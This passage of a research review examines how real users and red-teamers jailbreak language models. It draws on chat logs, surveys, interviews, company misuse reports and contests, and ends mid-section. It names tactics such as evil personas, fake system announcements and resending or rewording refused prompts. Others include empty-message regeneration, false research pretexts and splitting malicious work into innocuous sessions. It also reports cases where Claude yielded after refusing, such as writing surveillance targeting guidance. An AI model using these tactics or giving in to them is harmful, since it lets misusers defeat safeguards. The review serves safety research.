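Even the user counts are rough, because WildChat identifies users by internet address. Deshmukh and colleagues often found near-identical prompts coming from different addresses. Several people might have copied a prompt from the same Discord server, or one person might have switched between networks or VPNs. Many people can also share an address and be counted as a single user. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chatbot use changes over time, removed 3,099 addresses that probably belonged to shared networks or were implausibly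 busy, along with their 677,000 conversations.

Most of this activity was about sex. Sexual content accounted for 88.5% of the user turns in WildChat that OpenAI's tool flagged, and the three prompts with openly erotic names make up about two-thirds of the uses in the table. This matches the sexual role-play that Shen and colleagues found on FlowGPT. The best-documented tactics in logs are therefore those people use to get erotica. These may fail for requests about weapons, which developers guard against more heavily.

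### Mining the logs for unknown tactics

Searching for copies can find only prompts that somebody has already collected. JailbreakHunter compares logged queries with 666 reported jailbreaks, which also catches variants of them. *WildTeaming at Scale* tried to extract tactics that nobody had listed. Its mining stage had five steps, and each affected what the researchers could find.

The team took single-turn conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and an early WildChat release of about 570,000 conversations, and kept those in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged either the prompt or the reply. They included flagged replies because the tool sometimes misses subtle prompts.

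This removes every multi-turn attack, along with any attempt in which neither message triggered the tool. Zheng and colleagues give examples of harmful messages that the tool missed. One expressed a racist idea as a few lines of computer code, and another asked the model to finish a sentence instead of answering a question. Both disguised the harmful content, so the filter probably removes inventive attempts more often than blunt ones, unless the reply triggered the tool.

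The team then sent the remaining prompts to Tulu2-7B, a small model with light safety training, and kept those for which Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judged the response harmful. The team reasoned that even light safety training should stop a blunt request, so a prompt that got through probably contained some tactic. This left about 16,850 prompts, roughly 1% of the conversations in the two logs.

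Some blunt requests evidently succeeded as well. Two of the tactics the team later listed, asking politely and asking for something harmful but rare, do little to disguise the request.

The filter also removes attacks that fail on Tulu2 but work on other models. A small model may be unable to decode a cipher that GPT-4 decodes easily, so it gives a useless answer and the filter drops the prompt. The researchers found no ciphers among the tactics they identified by hand, but because of this filter, that is weak evidence that users don't try them.

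The researchers read about 200 of the surviving prompts and wrote definitions for 35 seed tactics. Some, such as an evil persona or a good chatbot paired with a bad one, are familiar from shared prompts. Others include forbidding the model to apologize, turning the request into a game, hiding it inside a translation task, and asking for the answer as a play script or a data file. Another is asking the model to write out its expected refusal and then continue past it.

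GPT-4 extracted the tactics from each prompt in two passes. It first reduced the prompt to a plain harmful request. It then received both versions and the list of seed tactics, and had to name every tactic in the original, quote the words that showed it and explain why it applied. If a tactic wasn't on the list, GPT-4 could define a new one. For the earlier scene with the retired librarian, the first pass should produce the question of who the murderer is, and the second should name the use of a fictional character as a tactic.

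The team instructed GPT-4 that users start with a simple request and revise it to get past safeguards, but often there may have been no simpler request. The team's example of an "irrelevant distractor" is a prompt for a 1990s-style cartoon about a giant pink alpaca in the police, with some attention to the alpaca's body. The team also counts a demand for a very long story with a lot of dialogue as a distraction. The alpaca could be there to disguise the request, but it is at least as likely that the user wanted it in the story.

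The way people revise story prompts supports the second reading. Deshmukh and colleagues traced these revisions in WildChat and found that more than half of 165,846 edits concerned the plot or the description of a character. Such details are usually what the user is asking for, so GPT-4 may have recorded many ordinary creative choices as jailbreak tactics.

GPT-4 produced about 105,000 tactic descriptions. The team grouped them by definition because tactics with very different names often meant the same thing. Software converted each definition into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped the embeddings with a similarity threshold of 0.75, which left about 5,700 clusters.

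The clusters are uneven, so their total, like the total of 131 groups of shared prompts, isn't a count of separate ideas. One cluster collects seven ways of saying that the request is fictional. Another, about playing a character who breaks rules, also includes threatening the model's existence, which fits better with persuasion.

The WildTeaming team highlighted several tactics that it considered new:

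- putting a content warning or disclaimer before the harmful content
- assigning blame if the model doesn't comply
- wrapping harm in humor
- faking a system announcement that overrides the rules
- inventing a hierarchy, for example by addressing the model as a low-ranking soldier
- claiming that a job requires the request, such as writing jokes for a talk show
- moving responsibility away from the model and the user
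- stating that everyone affected has already consented

Not all of these tactics were new. The fake announcement closely resembles the developer modes in prompts that people shared in 2023, and some versions of DAN already punished refusals by deducting points. The content warning and the claim of consent are more likely to be new. They are excuses that people might offer one another, and using them takes no technical knowledge.

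The mined prompts also include some that were shared online. For example, the team illustrates the tactic of banning apologies with an Alphabreak prompt, one of the seven in WildChat's table. Someone used each tactic found in the logs, but that person may have pasted it from a forum. The team later combined the mined tactics into automated attacks.

### Have users reached a limit?

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025), a study of the same logs, concludes that users' ingenuity has a limit. It combines 2,224,629 conversations from six datasets, with almost 90% from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The rest came from ShareGPT, where people posted their ChatGPT conversations, from the volunteer project OpenAssistant, and from two red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON.

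The team used toxicity scores with a threshold of 0.5 to divide the conversations into three types. A conversation counted as a successful jailbreak if both the user and the model wrote something toxic, as an unsuccessful jailbreak if only the user did, and as normal otherwise. This gave 36,288 successful and 73,941 unsuccessful jailbreaks. The team then sampled up to 10,000 conversations of each type from each dataset, which left 103,981 for analysis.

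Creo and colleagues compared the types on 12 measures of complexity, including length, variety of vocabulary, readability, how far software could compress the text and how predictable a language model found it. They reported the differences as Cliff's delta. For values X and Y drawn at random from two groups, it is

δ = P(X > Y) − P(X < Y).

The effect size, delta, runs from −1 to 1, and the team treated anything between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible. Only three of 36 comparisons fell outside that range, all between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations. Messages in successful jailbreaks were longer (0.20), had a less varied vocabulary (−0.18) and scored lower on a compression measure (−0.16). A delta of 0.20 means that a random message from a successful jailbreak is longer than a random normal one about 60% of the time, ignoring ties. The other two differences may largely result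 from the difference in length, since longer texts repeat more words.

The team also reports an average delta of 0.016, but this is weak evidence that the groups are similar, because large positive and negative differences could cancel out. The finding that 33 of the 36 comparisons showed negligible differences is better evidence.

Creo and colleagues argue from these results that users cannot make their jailbreaks much more complex than ordinary conversation, perhaps because of limits on language or thought. If so, developers can solve the problem, and the danger comes mainly from researchers who publish more sophisticated attacks that others can copy.

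The study's method of sorting conversations can't support that conclusion. Because intent is hard to measure at this scale, the study defines a jailbreak as any conversation that produces harmful content, whatever the user intended. This definition includes conversations where a user trades insults with a chatbot or asks for a crude story that the model readily writes.

The opposite mistake, counting an attack as a normal conversation, is more serious. The sorting also requires the user's side to be toxic, so it misses attacks written in clean, polite language even if the model's reply is toxic. If the reply is dangerous but written in dry technical prose, neither side may register as toxic. So the best-disguised attacks end up in the comparison group, and errors in both directions make the groups look more alike than they are.

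Complexity measures such as readability and vocabulary scores can't show whether a prompt contains a clever idea. The librarian scene, for example, is written in ordinary prose, which is partly why it works. The scores do vary with the setting. The largest differences between datasets (−0.45 for length) were between the two DEF CON events, which drew on the same community, so the task or format may affect the scores more than the participants' skill does.

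Creo and colleagues also report that none of their measures follows a power law, in which extreme values are relatively common. They take this as a sign of a bound, but the exponential and lognormal distributions they tested as alternatives make extreme values rarer without setting an upper limit.

In WildChat, the models changed more than the users did, at least for openly toxic requests. The toxicity of users' messages stayed roughly level over time, while the toxicity of replies fell in June 2023 (−0.217) and mostly stayed lower. Creo and colleagues attribute this drop to updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

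### Larger and newer logs

WildChat kept growing until July 2025. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) describes WildChat-4.8M as its largest public release, with conversations from several generations of OpenAI models, up to GPT-4.1-mini and o1. The full collection has 4.74 million conversations, but researchers must request access to it. The open version leaves out 1.54 million toxic conversations, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). These make up about a third of the collection and are the conversations most likely to contain jailbreaks.

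The remaining 3.2 million conversations also represent fewer people than their number suggests. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (2025) gives a total of 1.8 million users, but *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators* found more than 330,000 duplicate conversations. It also reduced about a million English conversations to 247,830 by removing those with frequently repeated wording. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* found huge spikes in daily conversations late in the period and used only data from before September 2024, to avoid activity that wasn't really conversation.

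Other collections cover more companies. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes ShareChat, which contains conversations that users made public from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Perplexity and Claude up to October 2025. Its successor, *sharetrawl*, had 244,484 conversations from nine platforms in September 2026 and keeps toxic replies. Both are more recent than WildChat, but they have the same selection problem as forum posts because people choose which conversations to publish.

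### What users do after a refusal

Two 2026 studies used the full version of WildChat-4.8M to examine how people react when a chatbot refuses a request, which a collection of single prompts can't show.

Refusals are rare overall. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found them in about 2.5% of sampled responses in LMSYS-Chat-1M and under 1% in WildChat. They are much more common for some requests. Deshmukh and colleagues found that models refused about 23% of sexually explicit story prompts and 1.9% of other story prompts.

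Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used the randomness in chatbots' replies to test whether refusals drive people away. In one case, two users sent Vicuna-13B the same request for a violent gangster's speech, and it refused one and answered the other. Kireyev compared many such cases. Refusals measurably drove people away in seven of the 13 main comparisons, which also drew on LMSYS-Chat-1M.

Users who sent another message after a refusal mostly kept trying to get an answer. A language model classified 3,046 such messages. Of those that weren't empty, 58% repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% escalated with jailbreak tactics such as personas, DAN-style prompts or threats, compared with 6.5% of messages sent after an answered request. The figures for refusals exclude users who gave up, so they don't measure the share of all refused users who try a jailbreak.

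Some users got past a refusal by sending an empty message, which makes the model generate another reply. In a spot check, that reply frequently contained what the model had just refused to write. Among GPT-3.5 conversations selected for risky content, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. In every other group, empty messages were at most 5.5% of the total. Kireyev traces the difference to persistent users of that service. WildTeaming's method could not have found this tactic, because it extracts tactics from text and an empty message has none.

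Users also resend the same prompt. Among the sensitive story prompts that Deshmukh and colleagues studied, 17% of those sent after a refusal repeated the previous prompt within two hours, compared with 8% of those sent after other replies. For the average user, about 36% of these resends were not refused. When users tried both the old conversation and a new one, resending worked 7% of the time in the old one and 28% of the time in the new one. A likely reason is that the earlier refusal stays in the old conversation and makes another refusal more likely.

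Most records of single conversations don't show how users revise their prompts. Deshmukh and colleagues linked each revised story prompt to its closest earlier version, which was in a different conversation 94.2% of the time. WildTeaming's filters could keep the version that finally worked and drop the failures before it. Logs contain failed attempts, but researchers have to link them to see the sequence.

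Deshmukh and colleagues also found that in 83.1% of cases, the first jailbreak prompt was the earliest version in its family of similar prompts. They conclude that users typically start with a jailbreak instead of turning to one after a refusal. Their method of building the families may exaggerate this, because it grouped prompts that shared enough three-word sequences near the beginning. If someone sends a short request, gets refused and returns with the same request behind a long DAN template, the two prompts begin differently. The second prompt then starts a new family, and the jailbreak is counted as the user's first attempt.

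Kireyev's figures show that some users escalate after a refusal, but others probably open with a jailbreak. A user who keeps a template on hand has little reason to try the plain request first, while someone without one may improvise only after the chatbot refuses.

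## Surveys, interviews and misuse reports on who jailbreaks and why

Chat logs show what people typed, but seldom why. Researchers have asked some of these people directly, in a survey of ordinary users and interviews with enthusiasts. AI companies have investigated a third group, customers they suspected of crime, spying or weapons work.

### A survey of regular chatbot users in Britain

For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed UK adults in June and July 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They first screened 3,270 people, chosen to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity, and invited the 1,166 (35.7%) who used a chatbot at least once a week to the main survey. The final sample was 906, after they removed people who rushed, failed a quality check or turned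 out not to use chatbots.

The survey questions didn't use the word "jailbreaking", since people may do it without calling it that. The survey first asked whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused an answer or a task. It then asked those who said yes whether they had ever tried to make the chatbot output something it had refused at first. Of the 231 people who had tried, 114 chose "once" and 117 chose "frequently", the only option above "once".

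What share that is depends on the base.

| Base | People | Share who had tried |
|---|---|---|
| Regular users who had noticed a refusal | 351 | 66% |
| Regular users with a reported answer about refusals | 834 | 27.7% |
| All regular users in the final sample | 906 | 25.5% |
| All UK adults | (estimate) | about 9% |

Grosse and Ebert give both "a fourth" (the third row) and 28% (the second row). The first row shows that two-thirds of regular users who had noticed a refusal tried to get around it, though most regular users had never noticed one. The last row is the share of adults who were regular users multiplied by the share of regular users who had tried, so it leaves out anyone who used chatbots less than weekly.

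The question is broader than most definitions of a jailbreak because it counts people who only reworded a request. Many of the 231 probably did only that. In the logs that Kireyev studied, rewording or repeating a refused request was almost three times as common as escalating with jailbreak tactics. Some of the "refusals" may have been technical errors, since 47 people said they noticed the refusal because the chatbot showed an error. But the survey does not count people who start with a ready-made template and never see a refusal.

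The motives were almost evenly split. Exploring the chatbot's capabilities or boundaries was named by 129 people, entertainment by 121 and getting specific information by 120. Grosse and Ebert report these as 14.2%, 13.4% and 13.2%, but those are shares of all 906 regular users. Among the 231 who had tried, each motive applied to more than half, because people could choose several. (The published count of people with a single motive, 191, can't be right, because 65 named two and 38 named all three. That leaves 128, which also fits the totals for each motive.)

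The even split partly reflects the options the survey offered. It listed only two motives until people who tested a draft suggested a third, testing boundaries. Someone who wanted erotica would probably have ticked "fun or entertainment". Someone who wanted help with a fraud could have ticked "to obtain desired information", and so could anyone who had been refused an answer to an innocent question. Two people wrote in their own reasons. One was writing a book with a gory scene, and the other said the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request.

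Men were about twice as likely as women to have tried jailbreaking (168 of 520 men, compared with 60 of 380 women). People who rated themselves as more skilled with chatbots also tried more often. But when Grosse and Ebert put these and other traits into a single regression model, none of them reliably predicted who had tried.

### Interviews with people who attack models

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. They began with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each to suggest others. The interviewees' jobs included professor, software engineer, artist, penetration tester (someone who breaks into computer systems to test their security) and inventory worker at a cannabis farm. Eight of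 the 28 had doctorates. These people have more in common with the few accounts that posted jailbreaks for months than with the weekly users in the British survey.

The interviews ran to almost 27 hours of video, and many participants demonstrated an attack while they talked. Inie and colleagues used grounded theory, a method that builds an explanation from interviews instead of testing one chosen beforehand. They attached 265 different labels to more than 2,000 passages, then merged the labels into categories. They mostly avoid reporting how many participants held a view, so the study is good evidence that a motive or tactic exists, but not of how common it is.

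Inie and colleagues describe jailbreaking as a search for limits, done by hand and without malice, often borrowing from other people. It also requires what they call an alchemist mindset, a willingness to try combinations without knowing why they work. The absence of malice partly reflects how they chose participants, since they looked for people who shared their attacks openly. They also acknowledge that nobody was likely to confess to a crime in an interview.

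Most participants attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity, for fun or because they worried about the technology. One wanted the public to see that safeguards fail against a clever opponent. Others did it for a job, hoping to get one, or for attention on social media. Some treated it as a game with a goal, such as getting the model to explain how to raise the dead.

Inie and colleagues sorted what people did into 12 strategies in five categories.

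| Category | Strategies | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Code and encoding; prompt injection; stylizing | Writes in code or a cipher, imitates a system instruction, or adjusts the tone |
| Rhetoric | Persuasion and manipulation; Socratic questioning | Distracts the model, asks for a little more each turn, or poses naive questions that bring out prejudice |
| Possible worlds | Emulation; world building | Describes an imaginary computer or a world with other rules |
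| Fictionalizing | Switching genres; re-storying; role-play | Asks for a poem or game, redirects a story, or assigns a character |
| Stratagems | Scattershot; meta-prompting | Regenerates replies, starts a new chat, or asks the model how to prompt it |

Several of these techniques are rare or missing in the collections of shared prompts. People were already using encoding in the winter of 2022–23, but none of the 11 large groups of prompts that Shen and colleagues found is built around it. Regenerating a reply and starting a new chat leave no text to post, and gradual escalation is awkward to write up for others to copy. Forum collections therefore cover a narrower range of what enthusiasts tried than the enthusiasts' own accounts do.

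A professional aim can produce its own tactic, such as Socratic questioning. One participant described a grid with types of attack along one side and attributes such as gender, age and ethnicity along the other. The tester works through the combinations to find where the model is most likely to show bias. Covering the whole grid is useful to someone who has to report on a model's weaknesses, but not to someone who wants one forbidden answer.

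Participants also disagreed about what counts as success. Professionals looked for ways the model fails, while hobbyists often wanted it to obey. Sometimes participants were satisfied even when it disobeyed. One asked for a fight between a Tolkien character and a Marvel one, and got a story in which the two characters sat in the woods, discussed their feelings and hugged. A judge would score that as a failure, but the participant found it funnier than the fight would have been. Another participant wrote the model's hidden instructions himself, including a secret it must not reveal, so that he could check whether his attack had really worked.

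Except for the professionals, most people spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack, and most kept no organized record of their prompts or the replies. Online, they mainly shared screenshots of results they liked.

### What companies report about malicious users

People who use chatbots for crimes such as stealing passwords are unlikely to say so in a survey, so evidence about them comes mainly from the companies whose models they use. Google (2025) introduced an analysis of how attackers used its Gemini chatbot by warning that research studies don't necessarily reflect what attackers do.

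One recurring tactic is to give a false but ordinary reason for a request. In November 2025, Google reported that attackers had posed as security researchers or as students in a "capture the flag" competition, where contestants break into practice systems. In one case, an attacker asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system that had already been compromised, and Gemini declined to give a detailed answer. The attacker then presented the request as part of a competition and got useful information. According to Google, the same person kept using this pretext for several weeks, for phishing among other things. This resembles the reuse of a jailbreak template, although the attacker had good reason not to post the pretext online.

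Another tactic is to split a harmful job into parts that look harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026, describes an Iranian user who built malware and fake login pages. Claude, Anthropic's model, refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards worked less consistently when the user broke the work into ordinary web-development tasks and spread them over smaller sessions. A group in Yemen developing guided weapons also divided its work between sessions and hid what the software was for. Anthropic blocked many but not all of its requests.

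Some users reworded their requests when Claude objected. When Claude objected to the political criteria in a scheme for scoring a radio station's staff, the operator renamed the criteria in neutral terms and kept the scheme. The operator of an election-manipulation platform in Malaysia negotiated milder wording after refusals and kept building toward the same capability. In a Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused to write a report for the security services, but after further prompting it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control.

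One interviewee in Inie and colleagues' study predicted that tactics exploiting uncertainty about what is appropriate would outlast plain orders to ignore the rules. The company cases fit his prediction, but a handful of selected cases can't show which tactics have become more common.

Role-play appears in these cases too, but often to help with the task itself. Chinese operators told Claude to act as a government analyst because they wanted reports that read like a government analyst's. Another user drafting a proposal for a naval weapon had Claude play a hostile reviewer and used the criticism to improve the next draft. It is hard to say whether such roles were meant to make Claude less likely to refuse, to improve the result or both.

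Some harmful uses needed no jailbreak in the usual sense. A company in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people, while the apps told customers that everyone was human. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single conversation revealed the business behind it. In another case, a platform for life-science researchers sent a competitor's more permissive model the prompts that Claude would refuse, so users could get around a refusal without rewording their prompts.

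At least one malicious user, with money and engineers, searched for attacks systematically, much as researchers do. An AI lab that wanted to copy Claude's abilities tested over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the reasoning that Claude normally keeps hidden. Most failed, and the lab used the ones that worked in a larger operation.

Companies choose which misuse cases to publish. Anthropic says that its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked them as the most notable and novel. Its August 2025 report also presents "several recent examples" (Anthropic, 2025). The 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 are a broader source, but they still include only people who were caught. People split a task into innocent parts to avoid detection, so published cases may understate how often this works.

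Companies also learn of some cases through break-in investigations and outside tips. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) draws partly on investigations by its security firm Mandiant, which can identify attackers whose prompts weren't flagged. Anthropic found one propaganda operation through a tip from outside investigators and another through a tip from OpenAI. Companies mostly describe the prompts in these cases without publishing them, so outside researchers can't sort them by tactic as they have done with forum posts.

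### How motive shapes tactics

None of these sources measures motive and tactic together in a large group. Grosse and Ebert asked people why they tried jailbreaking, but not how they went about it. Inie and colleagues asked both but didn't count the answers. Companies have to infer a motive from what an operation did. The link between motive and tactic is therefore partly inferred from what different people need.

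Someone who wants erotica needs a chatbot that stays in character for a long scene. A persona template that does this is worth saving and reusing, and if the chatbot refuses, the user can just try again. This fits the logs, where sexual content dominates the flagged messages in WildChat and a few hundred people sent the same templates repeatedly.

Someone testing a limit may need only one surprising reply, on almost any subject. A new trick is more interesting to them than a reliable old one, and the answer doesn't have to be true, because a made-up one is good enough for a screenshot. The Advanced prompts in the Shen collection included an instruction to answer even if the model had to make something up.

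Invented code is useless to someone who needs malware, because it won't run. This person also has to keep their account over many sessions, and companies can easily detect a famous jailbreak prompt. A request that looks like a programmer's daily work is safer, but the user must know enough to divide the job into parts and combine the results.

A novelist who wants help with a gory scene can honestly explain what the scene is for, but an attacker can falsely give the same explanation in the same words. If a dataset contains only the prompts, its labelers can't tell the two apart, and they have to decide whether to count the explanation as a jailbreak tactic.

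These groups overlap. In the British survey, 103 of the 231 people who had tried to get past a refusal gave more than one reason. Even so, the term "real users" covers several populations. Persistent users dominate a count of prompts, as they did in WildChat, but have less weight in a count of people. The users in Anthropic's cases would barely affect either count, although they did some of the most serious harm.

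## Attacks by recruited red-teamers and contest entrants

Recruited red-teamers may work for pay, for a prize or as part of a university course. The organizer usually decides what they attack and when they stop, whereas people who write jailbreaks for themselves make those decisions on their own. The organizer's decisions affect which attacks end up in the data.

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 38 exercises with human attackers and 190 automated methods. Time limits ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks. Some organizers gave participants little instruction beyond "make the AI behave badly", while others named one area of risk and listed its subcategories.

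Feffer and colleagues tested whether the instructions matter by giving a language model 45 versions of real instructions and having it produce 22,500 attacks on five models. Instructions that named the risk very broadly or very precisely led to more successful attacks than those in between. Including examples of harm raised the success rate, while including definitions of harm lowered it. The effects on people may differ, since language models are sensitive to small changes in wording.

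### Thirty minutes per person at Scale AI

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known comparison of paid red-teamers with automated attacks. Most of the team worked at Scale AI, a company that tests models for developers. The models it tested are now old, so the success rates are only of historical interest, but researchers still use the attacks.

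Nearly all the red-teamers had tested at least three leading language models before release. All were American or Canadian, spoke English natively and had a degree. A minority had studied chemistry, biology or cybersecurity at university. At least six of them attacked each defense.

The red-teamers tried to get four defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to comply with 240 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Two of the defenses, RR and CYGNET, disrupt the model's internal activity when it starts to produce something harmful. LAT trains the model to stay safe while researchers disturb its internal activity, and DERTA trains it to refuse even partway through an answer. None of the models had an additional filter.

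The first red-teamer had up to 30 minutes to get an answer through a chat window, and could choose between three settings for how random the replies were. If the answer covered only part of the request, a second red-teamer started from scratch. A reviewer then checked any attack that the red-teamer called fully successful. If the reviewer rejected it, a third red-teamer tried, and a second reviewer checked the result. None of the red-teamers saw what the others had done. Finally, Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge every attack the reviewers had accepted, and discarded those it rejected.

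For comparison, they ran six published automated attacks on three of the defenses, with default settings. They reported an "ensemble" figure, which counts a request as a successful jailbreak if any of the six attacks worked on it. They didn't run the automated attacks on CYGNET, so the zeros for it in the table come from its developers.

| Attacker | RR | LAT | DERTA | CYGNET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
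| Human red-teamers | 51.7% | 75.4% | 87.9% | 70.4% |
| Any of the automated attacks | 8.3% | 10.0% | 68.3% | 0% |
| Best single automated attack | 5.4% | 5.8% | 35.0% | 0% |

The red-teamers beat the ensemble by 19.6 points on DERTA, 43.4 on RR and 65.4 on LAT. CYGNET looked safer than RR against automated attacks, but the red-teamers broke it more often than RR. A developer who used only automated attacks to choose between the two might have picked the one that was weaker against people.

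In another test, the red-teamers tried to recover knowledge about dangerous biology from a model that researchers had trained to forget it. Few of them knew much biology, and 30 minutes proved too short, so Li and colleagues removed the time limit and stopped after a total of 240 hours of work. On the 43 questions, the red-teamers beat the ensemble by 25.6 points.

### An unequal comparison

Li and colleagues warn against treating these results as a direct comparison of human and automated attacks. The largest difference is that the red-teamers could use multiple turns, while all six automated attacks had to work in a single prompt. Among the successful human attacks on HarmBench requests, 91.6% took more than one turn.

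The published rates imply 685 human successes across the four defenses, so only about 57 of them took a single turn. That is 6% of the 960 combinations of request and defense, no better than the ensemble's results on RR and LAT. The participants were not asked to try with only one prompt, so this figure doesn't show how well they would do under that limit, and the study can't separate the advantage of being human from the advantage of having a conversation.

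Up to three red-teamers could work on a request for up to 90 minutes in total, sending as many messages as they liked. The automated attacks had a fixed number of steps, though they cost far less to run. Two of the six automated attacks also used the model's internals, which no red-teamer could see.

The judging was stricter for human attacks than for automated ones. A human attack counted only if it was judged successful by the person who wrote it, a reviewer and GPT-4o, which rejected between 6% and 12% of the attacks that reviewers had accepted. An automated attack had to pass only GPT-4o and one reviewer. The human success rates are therefore probably a little too low, which makes the gap between human and automated attacks harder to dismiss as an error in judging.

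The ensemble figure is an upper bound only for those six attacks at their default settings, though Li and colleagues call it an upper bound on automated attacks. RR belongs to a family of defenses called circuit breakers. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reported that an attacking model trained against a circuit-breaker defense broke it on every HarmBench request tested. Much of the 2024 gap between human and automated attacks therefore came from how little the automated attacks adapted to their target, whereas people read the refusal and try something else.

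### Why Crucible found the opposite

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) reported that automated attacks had a higher success rate than manual ones (69.5% versus 47.6%). The data came from Crucible, a free website where people attack language models to solve puzzles. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts on 30 puzzles. Many of the puzzles ran on GPT-3.5, which was already dated.

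"Automated" means different things in these studies. At Scale AI, researchers ran published algorithms without adjusting them to the target. On Crucible, a user looked at a particular puzzle and wrote a program to attack it. Of the 347 cases that Mulla and colleagues counted as automated, 187 also included sessions in which the user worked on the puzzle by hand. The Crucible results therefore compare people who used programs with people who didn't.

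The puzzles also suited automated attacks. In many of them, the model guards a "flag", a secret string of characters, and the website can check at once whether a user has found it. A program can therefore try hundreds of variations and stop when one works. In one session, a program attacking a chatbot connected to a database failed 613 times before a request with a misspelled table name revealed the flag. HarmBench requests have no such test, so the attacker needs a judge to decide whether an attack succeeded, and a program that relies on an unreliable judge may pursue attacks that don't really work.

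In many Crucible puzzles, the player tries to extract a harmless secret that the model protects only because it was instructed to. These aren't jailbreaks in the usual sense, so success on Crucible is weak evidence about how easily the same person could get a model to give instructions for a crime.

The unit of success differs as well. Mulla and colleagues count pairs of a user and a puzzle, so if ten people try a puzzle and four solve it, the success rate is 40%. Li and colleagues count requests, and a request is a success if anyone in the chain of red-teamers breaks it. The choice of unit has a huge effect on Crucible's results:

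| What is counted | By hand | With automation |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of a user and a puzzle | 47.6% | 69.5% |
| Puzzles that at least one user solved | 28 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The advantage of automation almost disappears when the results are counted more like those in the Scale AI study. This count favors manual work because many more people tried it, but the count by pairs also has problems. The overall success rate per attempt was only 1.97%.

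Crucible's users also chose whether to automate their attacks. Those who could write an attack program, and cared enough about a puzzle to do so, were probably more skilled and persistent than the average user. The median user made 18 attempts across all puzzles, while the most active user made 37,698, more than a sixth of all attempts. Over two-fifths of users never solved a puzzle.

The way Mulla and colleagues identified automation adds to this problem. They first labeled sessions with ten or fewer requests as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated, then used a classifier and two language models for less obvious cases. Someone who gave up after three requests therefore counted as a manual failure. To some extent, the study compares people who left early with people who kept going.

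(The published average of 472.5 attempts per automated session can't be right. With 868 such sessions, it would mean about 410,000 attempts, almost twice the number in the whole dataset. If the manual average of 8.0 is correct, the total leaves about 72 attempts per automated session, which is still nine times as many.)

Mulla and colleagues suggest that puzzle difficulty may also affect the comparison, since people have little reason to write a program for a puzzle they can solve by hand in five minutes. Difficulty probably explains why successful manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes, against 11.6 for automated ones. But it doesn't seem to explain the gap in success rates. If manual users had attempted the same mix of puzzles as automated users, with the same success rate on each puzzle, they would have succeeded about 48% of the time, nearly the same as their actual rate.

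The two studies don't contradict each other. The Scale AI study found that experienced people who could hold a conversation with the model beat unadapted algorithms limited to one prompt, and Crucible found that people who wrote programs solved more puzzles than people who didn't. Neither study compared how well the same people did with and without automation.

### People and a program on the same tasks

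Nasr and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison. They held an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, then compared the participants' results with those of an automated search on tasks that both had attempted.

The contest tested prompt injection, not jailbreaking. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something that an AI agent reads while working for a user. An agent is a program that can take actions such as sending email. In the contest, the instructions were meant to make the agent do a task its user hadn't asked for. The results are useful for comparing human attackers with automated ones, but they don't show which tactics make a chatbot answer a harmful request.

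Every challenge was beaten by at least one participant. The contest and the automated search overlapped on 29 combinations of task, model and defense. Participants together succeeded on all of them, and the search succeeded on 69% with up to 800 queries per combination. Only three participants tried all 29. The best of them reached 75%, about two combinations more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

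The participants' combined result is impressive partly because there were so many of them, and only one had to succeed on each task. The automated search ran only once on each task, and Nasr and colleagues expect it would have done much better with several independent runs.

They also argue that other ways of comparing people with programs can mislead. Contests attract beginners as well as experts, and some people submit the same thing repeatedly, so an average over all submissions understates how well skilled human attackers do. Counting the attempts needed for a first success is unfair to programs, which make many attempts in the time a person takes to write one. People also put more effort into some tasks than others, while a program can treat them all alike.

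The contest's own figures show how unreliable the average can be. Nasr and colleagues published success rates per submission for 30 pairings of a model with a defense, and for the same model and task without the defense. In 17 of the 30, attacks succeeded more often with the defense. For one Gemini model, the rate was 9.3% without the defense and 23.8% with it. This is probably because different people attempted the two versions, or because they had learned something from one before trying the other. It is unlikely that so many defenses helped the attackers.

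Prizes can also affect what people write. Participants lost points for every token in a successful attack, and the shortest attack on each challenge won $200, so they had good reason to cut unnecessary text, unlike the people who posted long jailbreaks on forums in 2023. A difference in length between the two sources may be due more to the scoring rules than to different tactics.

### Later contests against agents

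A larger contest ran on a platform owned by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To win, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it to the user in its final reply.

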